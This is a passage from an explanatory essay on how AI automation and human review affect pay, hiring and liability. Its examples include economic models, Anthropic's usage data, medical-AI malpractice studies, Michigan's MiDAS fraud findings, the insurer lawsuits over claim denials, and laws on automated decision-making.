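| 80% | $20,000 | $36,000 | **$56,000** | $38,000 | $36,200 |
| 95% | $50,000 | $24,000 | $74,000 | **$29,000** | $24,500 |
| 100% | $200,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 | $40,000 | **$22,000** |

A firm on its own should stop at 80%, because going to 100% would cost another $180,000 but save only $16,000 in wages. Ten firms that share a system should go to 95%, and a hundred should automate everything the AI can do.

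Li and colleagues estimated the 11% for a single firm by applying this model to 420 visual tasks across 263 American occupations. They surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts about how accurately each task has to be done. Most of the saving would come from partial automation. The estimate rises when firms share one system, and the firms that adopt it then typically automate most of the task.

That makes 11% a poor forecast for AI as a whole. It covers only computer vision, and it assumes that each firm pays for its own fine-tuning. Firms that rent a general-purpose model share its development cost with millions of other users, so their case is much closer to the right-hand column.

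The model may also be too optimistic about the middle rows. It assumes that people's working time falls in proportion to the uncertainty the AI removes, because people in psychological experiments choose faster when fewer outcomes are likely, but the radiologists are a counterexample. Software saves time more reliably when it takes over a whole case or step.

A firm can pay for both the software and the person without getting better work from either. *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems* (Zanardelli, 2025) simulated tasks of varying complexity and found that combining people with machines could give the best economic result on complex tasks, but only if each improved the other's work. Otherwise, the combination could do worse than either alone.

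### When one bad step spoils the job

Li and colleagues add up savings task by task, but the tasks in a job often depend on one another. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a cook, who has to follow every step in a recipe. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer called this kind of production "O-ring", after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

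*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to AI. In its model, output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, and when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others.

Suppose a consultant has nine hours to research, analyse and present a report, and the client pays only if all three steps go well. A step goes well 60% of the time if the consultant spends three hours on it, 80% with four and a half hours and 95% with nine. A consultant who does all three steps, with three hours for each, succeeds about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

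Now a machine becomes available that gets any one step right 50% of the time. Handing it the research frees three hours for the consultant's other steps, which raises the chance of a good report to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32%. A comparison on research alone would leave that step with the consultant, who is more likely than the machine to get it right.

| Machine's success rate on each step | Best number of steps to hand over | Chance of a good report |
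|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 22% |
| 50% | 1 | 32% |
| 80% | 2 | 61% |
| 97% | 3 | 91% |

The machine can improve for a long time without changing the job, until a small improvement makes it worth handing over another step. When its success rate reaches 95%, the consultant goes from doing the most important part of the report to doing none of it.

Pay can rise in the meantime. If a good report earns $10,000 and the machine handles two steps with an 80% success rate on each, the consultant's nine hours help bring in $6,080 on average, up from $2,160. If the machine can't present to clients at all, the firm needs a person for every report, and a consultant can claim much of that increase unless plenty of other people can present equally well. If the machine can do the whole report, it succeeds 51% of the time alone, so a firm with only one client gains $960 on average from employing the consultant.

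Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when a job's tasks depend on one another, indexes of "exposure" to AI, which add up the automatable tasks, overstate how many people will be displaced. That seems right as long as people remain better than AI at something the job needs. The same model implies that displacement will be abrupt once people are no longer better at any part of the job.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, makes a related argument about whole economies, in which the tasks that are hard to automate are "weak links". Suppose that every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and that tasks which now take up half of all working hours become instant and free. By the same formula as for the specialist's clinic, output doubles once everyone has moved to the remaining tasks, and then stops rising. If the automated tasks had taken up 90% of hours, output would rise tenfold.

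The order of the steps also matters. In *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study "chains", runs of consecutive steps that AI completes without a person in between. Suppose AI can do three of a job's six steps. If those three are consecutive, a person has to hand over and check the work once. If they alternate with human steps, a person has to do so three times, which at five minutes each takes 15 minutes instead of 5. It can therefore make sense to automate a step that a person does better if it falls between two automated ones. Consistent with this, Demirer and colleagues find that the steps AI performs tend to sit next to each other, and that AI does less in jobs where the suitable steps are scattered.

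### Who gains when AI may act alone

How much people gain from being the bottleneck depends on who else can do the remaining work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models an economy in which some people know more than others and AI either works alone or only assists.

Each person has a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1. Every project brings a problem of random difficulty, and a person with z = 0.6 can solve 60% of them. A solved problem is worth 1 and an unsolved one nothing. "Workers" take on projects. When they get stuck, they ask a "solver", a more knowledgeable colleague who does nothing but help. Each question takes up a fraction h of the time a project takes, whether or not the solver knows the answer, so one solver can support

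n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers with knowledge z. If h is 0.5 and z is 0.6, that makes five workers. With a solver at 0.9, the six of them complete 4.5 projects on average, compared with 3.9 if each worked alone. The arrangement keeps the person who knows most away from routine problems.

AI then arrives as any number of identical agents with a fixed level of knowledge. Autonomous agents can take on projects or answer questions, while assisting agents can only answer questions. Computing power is plentiful compared with people's time, but there are always more projects than people and agents can handle, so nobody is unemployed.

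The table shows the model's solutions for the paper's own examples, in which h is 0.5 and people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Basic AI has a worker's level of knowledge (0.425), and advanced AI has a solver's (0.85).

| | Pay of the least knowledgeable | Pay of the most knowledgeable | Everyone's total pay, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 | – |
| Basic AI that only assists | 0.43 | 1.56 | +0.5% |
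| Basic AI that also works alone | 0.27 | 2.00 | +10% |
| Advanced AI that only assists | 0.85 | 1.24 | +26% |
| Advanced AI that also works alone | 0.43 | 2.00 | +3% |

Without AI, the most knowledgeable person leads about 8.5 skilled workers, who each earn 0.81. With basic autonomous AI, this person instead leads about 3.5 agents, which cost 0.425 each because an agent could produce that much alone. The person solves every problem the agents can't and earns 2.00, which is more than without AI because the smaller team costs so much less.

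The least knowledgeable worker loses from the same change. This worker can't solve anything alone and used to get help from a solver with a knowledge level of 0.76. The best solvers now supervise AI, so the worker gets help from someone with a level of 0.53 and earns 0.27 instead of 0.36. Pay also falls for people who know exactly as much as the AI, from 0.58 to 0.43.

If the AI may only assist, it can't compete for projects. Spare computing power then has no other use, so its price falls to zero. The least knowledgeable workers can ask the AI about every problem and keep all the resulting output. The most knowledgeable people have no cheap AI agents to supervise, and when the AI is advanced, its free advice competes with theirs.

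Total output is always higher with autonomous AI, because agents that aren't helping anyone can take on projects themselves instead of sitting idle. But with advanced AI in this example, people's total pay rises by 26% if the AI only assists and by 3% if it also works alone. The owners of the computing power receive the rest of the extra output. A rule that keeps AI advisory would therefore reduce output but could raise most people's pay.

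Several of the model's assumptions favour assisting AI. Workers know when they are stuck and use every answer correctly, unlike the radiologists and fact-checkers. The model also fixes what each person knows, so it leaves out how workers learn to become solvers. Its results also depend on agents being scarce relative to projects and on the AI knowing less than the best humans. Ide and Talamàs show that if computing power outstrips the supply of projects, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, and that an AI able to solve every problem makes even the most knowledgeable people worse off. Both conditions matter more as AI improves.

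The model does help with a puzzle in the evidence. Ide and Talamàs cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which an AI assistant helped inexperienced customer-support staff much more than experienced ones. They also cite Berger and colleagues, who found that after ChatGPT's release, advertisements for entry-level office jobs fell while those for executives rose. If the first AI only assisted and employers expected the second to do routine work itself, both findings fit. (Interest rates were also rising when ChatGPT came out, and technology firms were cutting back anyway, so the job advertisements are weaker evidence.)

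*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) models workers who can either do a task or delegate it to a machine. In many of the paper's cases, inequality first falls and then rises as the technology improves, so an experiment with an early tool could wrongly suggest that a later one will also reduce inequality.

### Delegating to AI and working with it

Applying such models requires data on how often AI now works alone. The most detailed public data come from Anthropic, which sells the Claude models and classifies samples of their use. It counts a conversation as automated if Claude completes the task with little or no input from the user, as in "translate this document", and as augmented if Claude and the user work on it together.

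In November 2025, 52% of conversations on Claude's chat service were augmented and 45% were automated, according to Anthropic. PPC Land reports that the augmented share was 53% in February 2026. The balance seems stable, but chat makes up a shrinking share of use.

Anthropic (2026) compared chat and Cowork, a tool for office tasks, with Claude Code, which carries out longer jobs on a computer. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher on a 1-to-5 scale of how much Claude decides for itself. About two thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of task. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork, but one instruction in Claude Code. The gap remained when sessions used the same model, so product design seems to affect how much people delegate.

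None of this measures whether the person or the AI makes the decision. A user who asks for a translation, reads it and throws it away has still made the decision, even though the conversation counts as "automated". Counting conversations also gives a two-minute question the same weight as an agent's afternoon of work.

Anthropic also linked about 9,700 people's usage to their survey answers. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects, but this may be because people who like AI delegate more. The sample excluded infrequent users, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees. Respondents worried more about others than about themselves. While 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, over a third put a junior colleague's chance of doing so above 60%.

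### Hiring where agents do much of the work

Anthropic is an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents working interactively with employees logged six hours for every hour the employees worked. Output per person rose in coding, sales and contract processing, but human attention became the bottleneck. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week.

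*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, adds that agents spent about 80% of interactive session time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes the figure as 80% of delays rather than of session time. If the summary is right, eliminating the waits could make each session at most five times as fast. Employees responded by building tools to monitor their agents, and the share of work spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

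Junior staff made up 27% of the company's technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, notes that the company nevertheless tripled in size within a year and kept adding technical jobs. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

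The pattern resembles basic autonomous AI in Ide and Talamàs's model, where agents take routine work and experienced people supervise them. AI may not have caused the whole change, since a company growing that fast might want experienced staff anyway. The comparison of 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who hadn't is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the engineers weren't assigned at random. Anthropic is also an unusual employer, with a commercial interest in showing that its product does a lot of work.

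Evidence from other firms is consistent with this but more limited. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI, as the bottleneck theories would predict. All 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, so the sample probably leaves out firms that tried AI and gave up.

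A slowdown in hiring is easy to miss in layoff figures because it affects people who don't yet have the job. Not every employment study finds one. Li and colleagues cite work by Hampole and colleagues in which firms that adopted AI needed less labour for the affected tasks, but higher productivity and moving people to other work largely offset this, so net employment changed little.

Total employment at a firm can therefore stay level while beginners find it harder to get hired. To connect such changes to the degree of automation, researchers would need to record whether each firm's AI assists people or works alone. Job advertisements and most employment statistics don't include this information. Ide and Talamàs suggest measuring an AI system's "action quotient", its ability to act by itself, alongside its intelligence.

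## Who pays when a shared decision goes wrong

Some errors get past both the software and the person, and somebody then has to bear the loss. Measures of wages and output leave out this cost of automation. In medicine, the loss could fall on the patient, the clinician who signed, the clinician's employer or the software's maker. How the law assigns it also affects how careful each of them is beforehand.

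### When a review is worth its cost

Under negligence, people who cause harm pay for it only if they were careless. According to *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Canadian courts judge doctors by what a reasonable and prudent physician would have done in similar circumstances. Under strict liability, people pay even if they were careful. The standard example is a manufacturer whose product left the factory with a defect.

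In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should pay for it, because that party then has a reason to prevent it.

Suppose an error by a clinic's software costs the patient $10,000, and a $20 review catches 60% of errors. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, a review prevents an average of 0.01 × 0.6 × $10,000 = $60 of harm, so it is worth doing. If the software is wrong in 0.2% of cases, a review prevents only $12 of harm and isn't worth $20. The break-even point is one error in 300 cases.

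| Software's error rate | Harm per case without review | Harm per case with review | Harm plus the $20 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $40 | $60 |
| 0.2% | $20 | $8 | $28 |

A strictly liable clinic pays for all the harm, so it reviews at the higher error rate ($60 is less than $100) but not at the lower one ($28 is more than $20). Negligence leads to the same choices if courts follow a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. But under negligence, a clinic that reviews at the 1% rate has done its duty, so patients rather than the clinic bear the remaining $40 of harm.

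Negligence also requires a court to know the error rate and how many errors a review catches, and few clinics measure these. Strict liability doesn't require this information, and it also gives the clinic a reason to take precautions that no court would think to ask about.

### Liability on the wrong party

Suppose the clinic expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, perhaps because few patients sue. At the 1% error rate, a review then reduces the clinic's expected payout by $6, which is less than the review costs. The clinic therefore skips the review, and the total cost per case rises from $60 to $100.

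Too much liability is also wasteful. If a doctor expects an unreviewed error to do $100,000 of damage to their career, each review is worth $120 to them even at the 0.2% rate. The doctor will therefore review every case, although each review costs $20 and prevents only $12 of harm.

The maker may have a cheaper remedy than either of them. If $5 of extra testing per case would cut the error rate from 1% to 0.2%, the total cost would be $25 per case with no review, compared with $60 for the less-tested software plus a review. A maker who never pays for errors has no direct reason to spend the $5. A clinic that has to pay for errors would pay up to $40 more per case for the better software, so the market could solve the problem, but only if the clinic can tell which software is better before it buys.

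If the maker pays for every mistake, a clinic has little reason to replace an old camera that makes the software do badly, even though the clinic is the one that can replace it.

A similar gap can exist between an employee and an employer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task or hand it to an AI, with or without checking the result. In the paper's example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the worker's effort costs the institution 30% of what it costs the worker. If that effort costs the worker 2.5 units and the worker can't spot the AI's mistakes, handing over the task makes the worker 1.1 units better off and the institution 1.85 units worse off. If success were worth as much to the worker as to the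 institution, the worker would be 0.1 units better off doing the task than handing it over.

The choice changes at a threshold, so a small change in liability can have either no effect or a large one. Huang and colleagues also find that raising a worker's stakes doesn't always help the institution.

### Software that advises and software that decides

When software only advises, the professional usually remains liable. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts take this view and treat the AI as a tool that the doctor must use properly. Once a tool is accurate and common enough, a doctor might also be negligent for not using it.

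According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI adoption in medicine is still too uneven for using it to be customary or for not using it to be negligent. A doctor may be liable for following a wrong AI recommendation or for rejecting a right one. The review also cites a September 2026 opinion article, which reports that the body handling negligence claims for the health service in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The article advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason other than that the software made it.

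Under Calabresi's principle, the software's maker should pay for errors when nobody reviews the result. A family doctor who uses LumineticsCore, the autonomous eye exam, generally can't read a retinal photograph and would have to pay a specialist to check it. The maker, Digital Diagnostics, can test the software on thousands of eyes. It has said that it takes responsibility for the software's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance.

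Having the maker pay for missed diagnoses is good business as well as good policy, because few family doctors would buy the exam if they had to pay for them. The maker can also spread the risk across all the exams it sells. If one exam in 100,000 led to a $1 million claim, covering it would add $10 to the price of each exam.

The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, adopted a policy along these lines in 2019. Under the policy, developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses because they are in the best position to manage it. If an organisation requires doctors to use AI in a way that prevents them from avoiding harm, that organisation is liable. The association has a financial interest in this position, since its members would otherwise pay, but the economic argument for it is sound.

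Neither the policy nor the company's promise is a law. A patient can still sue the clinic, and the clinic remains responsible for its own mistakes, such as losing a referral or testing someone the exam isn't authorised for. Utah's promise not to discipline doctors merely for being named on an AI renewal also doesn't, by itself, stop a patient from suing.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

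In the United States, a jury may decide whether a doctor was negligent, and the likely verdict also influences settlements. Following standard care has traditionally protected doctors, so some scholars expected liability to discourage them from following unusual advice. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes the argument that the safest use of medical AI is therefore to confirm what the doctor already planned, which wastes much of its potential.

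For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) ran an experiment in March 2020 on a sample chosen to resemble the American population. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI advised either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

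*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German doctors. The doctors' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Higher ratings in the table mean less blame.

| What the doctor gave, and what the AI advised | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
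|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, as advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, against advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, American participants gave ratings 1.22 points higher when the AI had supported the doctor's choice of dose, whichever dose it was. Their ratings were also 0.68 points higher when the doctor gave the standard dose, whatever the AI had advised. By 2023, these effects had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29 points.

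A doctor who receives unusual advice therefore gains little protection by rejecting it. Participants in 2020 thought slightly better of the doctor who followed it, and those in the later samples rated the two choices about equally. However, the test ruled out only differences larger than half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.8 points on this scale. The German doctors' ratings are also imprecise, because only 248 doctors were spread over four scenarios.

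Participants in these experiments gave ratings, not verdicts, and didn't hear lawyers or expert witnesses argue. The studies also had no scenario without AI, so they can't show whether having the software makes a doctor more or less likely to lose a case.

In a 2025 study, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults stories about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the brain bleed, 72.9% held the radiologist liable, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. These figures come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, by AZmed, a company that sells radiology software. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist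 than missing it with no AI.

When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share who held the radiologist liable for the bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Many real tools raise false alarms more often than that because the conditions they look for are rare. A hospital that records how often its software is wrong may therefore protect both its patients and, if they are sued, its radiologists.

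In a 2026 follow-up, the same group varied how the radiologist worked. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants blamed a radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and 53% blamed one who read it twice. Both radiologists missed the bleed, so the second reading didn't help the patient in the scenario. In practice, an extra reading might catch something, but a department could also end up paying for readings mainly because they look careful, and lose the time that the AI was supposed to save. The researchers don't know whether a second reading would also reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

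### Reviewers who absorb blame and reviewers who shed it

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system, who may be only nominally in charge, can end up taking the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over what happened. She named this danger after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the person protects the system and its makers.

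One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of the aircraft. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots. They did make serious mistakes, but years of supervising automated flight had given them little practice at flying by hand at that height, and they had to take over just after the speed sensors failed.

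The doctor who signs 300 photographs by five o'clock is in a similar position. So is the psychiatrist quoted in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, who expects that if a machine's advice leads to a death, "ultimately, it's still going to be the doctor" who is at fault. From Calabresi's point of view, this puts liability in the wrong place, because whoever set the workload could probably prevent the error most cheaply.

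By contrast, Albright's explanation of why recommendations swayed bail judges implies that advice can protect the person who follows it from blame.

The two arguments are compatible, because a recommendation protects people who follow it and exposes people who don't. The juror experiments fit this, although the protection is only partial, since half of Bernstein's participants still blamed the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed.

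A reviewer who mainly wants to avoid blame will therefore override the software too rarely. Suppose the brain-bleed figures hold for errors of every kind, so that jurors blame a reviewer for 50% of the errors made by following the software and 73% of those made by overriding it. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding then carries less risk of blame only if the reviewer is at least 59% sure that the software is wrong. A reviewer who wanted only the right answer would override at anything above 50%. These failures to override happen after the reviewer has noticed a problem, so they add to the errors missed because nobody looked.

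### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a $52 million computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud and set their penalties. The agency was short of money. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan (2024). Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged failing to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions.

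The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its findings were wrong, comes from a partial review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The State of Michigan later reviewed all 62,784 cases in which someone received a fraud penalty and didn't appeal.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

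The agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random and may have given them stronger ones, so the table can't establish that human involvement halved the error rate.

The comparison could also understate what investigators did, because the review counted only people who received a penalty. Suppose the computer flagged 100 people, 85 of them wrongly, and investigators dismissed 73 of those 85 cases, or 86% of the computer's errors. They would then have penalised 27 people, 12 of them wrongly, a reversal rate of 44%. But the rate could also be 44% if investigators received better cases and dismissed nobody, which would mean they caught none of the errors. To distinguish between these explanations, the state would need to publish how many flagged people the investigators cleared.

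An error rate of 44% is very high for accusations of fraud, so having an investigator somewhere in the process was not an adequate safeguard. In all, the state overturned 43,928 findings, or 70% of those it reviewed, according to MIRS News Service. It had stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015, and only trained staff have made them since then, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

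The people accused of unemployment fraud in Michigan bore most of the loss for years. The state agreed in 2022 to settle a class action for $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024. More than 3,000 people can share the money, an average of less than $6,700 each, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* by Pitt Law, the claimants' lawyers. The state's Supreme Court had reduced the number of eligible people in a 2019 ruling, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022).

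Even at $200 a case, having a person review all 40,195 computer-only findings would have cost about $8 million, well under half of the settlement. But the agency saved that money immediately, while the settlement came about a decade later and covered only a small fraction of the people the agency had wrongly penalised.

### Lawsuits over denied insurance claims

Two large American health insurers face class actions over software that helps them deny coverage. Unlike Michigan, both say that people made the decisions, but no court has decided whether that is true.

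A lawsuit filed against UnitedHealth in November 2023 concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. According to the complaint, as summarised by Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Gene Lokken, who was 91 and had broken a leg and an ankle, received about 19 days of covered rehabilitation before UnitedHealth stopped paying. The family then paid for nearly a year of care. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer used the algorithm in place of doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth says the tool is only "a guide", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

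The complaint about nH Predict alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. Out of 10,000 denials, that is 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Social media posts often misreport this as a 90% error rate. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 18 reversals are very weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials.

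The news site STAT reported that internal documents set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. If managers enforced this target, employees kept the formal authority to decide but had little real authority, however accurate the predictions were.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth because federal law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth had told customers in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The two surviving claims therefore depend on whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, which it could have broken even if its algorithm was perfectly accurate.

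The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, and on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care. The company doesn't have to produce the source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using the tool in 2019. That timing doesn't establish that the algorithm caused the rise or that the extra denials were wrong.

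The case against Cigna concerns PxDx, a much simpler system that checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna's policy covers the procedure. Both sides set out their positions in a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna says this is inaccurate and that doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis and the policy before they approve a denial, and can reverse it on appeal.

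A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on each denial would get through 3,000 an hour. If the doctor's time costs $150 an hour, each denial costs 5 cents, which is too little to pay for reading a patient's file. Cigna says in part that nobody needed to read the files, because its policy already settled which diagnoses justified the procedure. That is a reasonable defence of automating the check, but a weaker one of telling patients that a doctor had judged their case, as the plaintiffs say Cigna did.

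The court has dismissed the plaintiffs' main claim, for the benefits themselves, because they couldn't point to anything in their health plans that required Cigna to cover the treatment or prohibited a system like PxDx. It has allowed claims that Cigna breached its duty to act in members' interests and violated California's law on unfair competition. (California also has a statute on who may make such decisions.)

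Appeals alone give an insurer little reason to be careful. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that 0.2% of patients appeal and 90% of them win. At those rates, an insurer that wrongly refuses to cover a $10,000 stay would end up paying an average of $18 through appeals. A $20 review would cost more than that, even if it caught every mistake. Regulators and angry customers add to the insurer's risk, but the main way to make it pay for the other 99.8% of cases is a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

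A court first has to certify the class. In the UnitedHealth case, a timetable set in May made the plaintiffs' motion due on December 31, 2026. In September, however, the court extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to September 18, shows no ruling on certification or the merits. In the case against Cigna, the company had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that month proposed that the plaintiffs apply for certification by October 29 and that Cigna respond in January 2027.

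## Where laws separate deciding from advising

The lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Cigna depend partly on what the insurers told customers about who makes decisions. Some laws, whatever a firm has promised, give people rights such as an explanation or a review when a machine makes an important decision about them. Lawmakers therefore have to define when a machine has made a decision, and firms can avoid the resulting duties by staying just outside the definition.

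### From "solely" to "materially influence"

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person can then generally ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

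Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision is still "solely" automated if a person routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result. Otherwise, a firm could avoid the rules by paying someone to approve every output. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took a similar view. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

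The UK has since put this idea into statute. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The section came into force on February 5, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. It also relaxed the rules by letting firms automate most significant decisions, provided that they inform people, let them respond and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. These conditions probably matter for DERM, the skin cancer software, when no dermatologist checks its decisions to discharge patients.

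The same Act sets a much weaker test of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as automated if an officer could have stepped in, even if that officer never looked at it.

California's privacy rules cover software used to replace or "substantially replace" human decisions. The version formally proposed in November 2024 also covered software used to "substantially facilitate" them, for instance by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a key factor. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that the agency dropped this wording after commenters asked for a narrower rule. Software now substantially replaces a human decision only if no human is involved.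 To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

The agency also removed insurance and criminal justice from the list of covered decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that narrowing the whole package, which includes cybersecurity audits, cut its estimated ten-year cost to businesses from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, but firms have until January 1, 2027 to comply with those on automated decisions.

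Colorado's test requires the least influence. Its legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when software "materially influences" an important decision. The output must be a nontrivial factor and affect the outcome, which it can do by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law's duties therefore apply even if a person carefully decides every case. They start on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

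All four laws cover hiring, so the table shows whether each law's duties on automated decisions would apply to an employer that uses software to assess applicants.

| How the employer uses the software | GDPR | UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rejects people and nobody looks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A manager rejects every low scorer without reading the application | Yes, on regulators' reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
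| A manager reads every application but nearly always follows the score | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| A manager treats the score as one modest factor among several | No | No | No | Yes |
| It summarises applications without scoring or ranking them | No | No | No | Usually not |

None of the four laws quantifies how much the prediction influences the decision. The third row is the hardest to classify because the software may largely determine the results even though a competent person has read every file. A case about a German credit score makes the GDPR entry unclear.

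### The credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German credit agency. It uses statistical methods to estimate the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan. It sells the resulting score to banks and other firms but doesn't lend money.

A lender refused a loan to a person identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to delete entries that OQ said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described in general terms how it calculated scores. It refused to say which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

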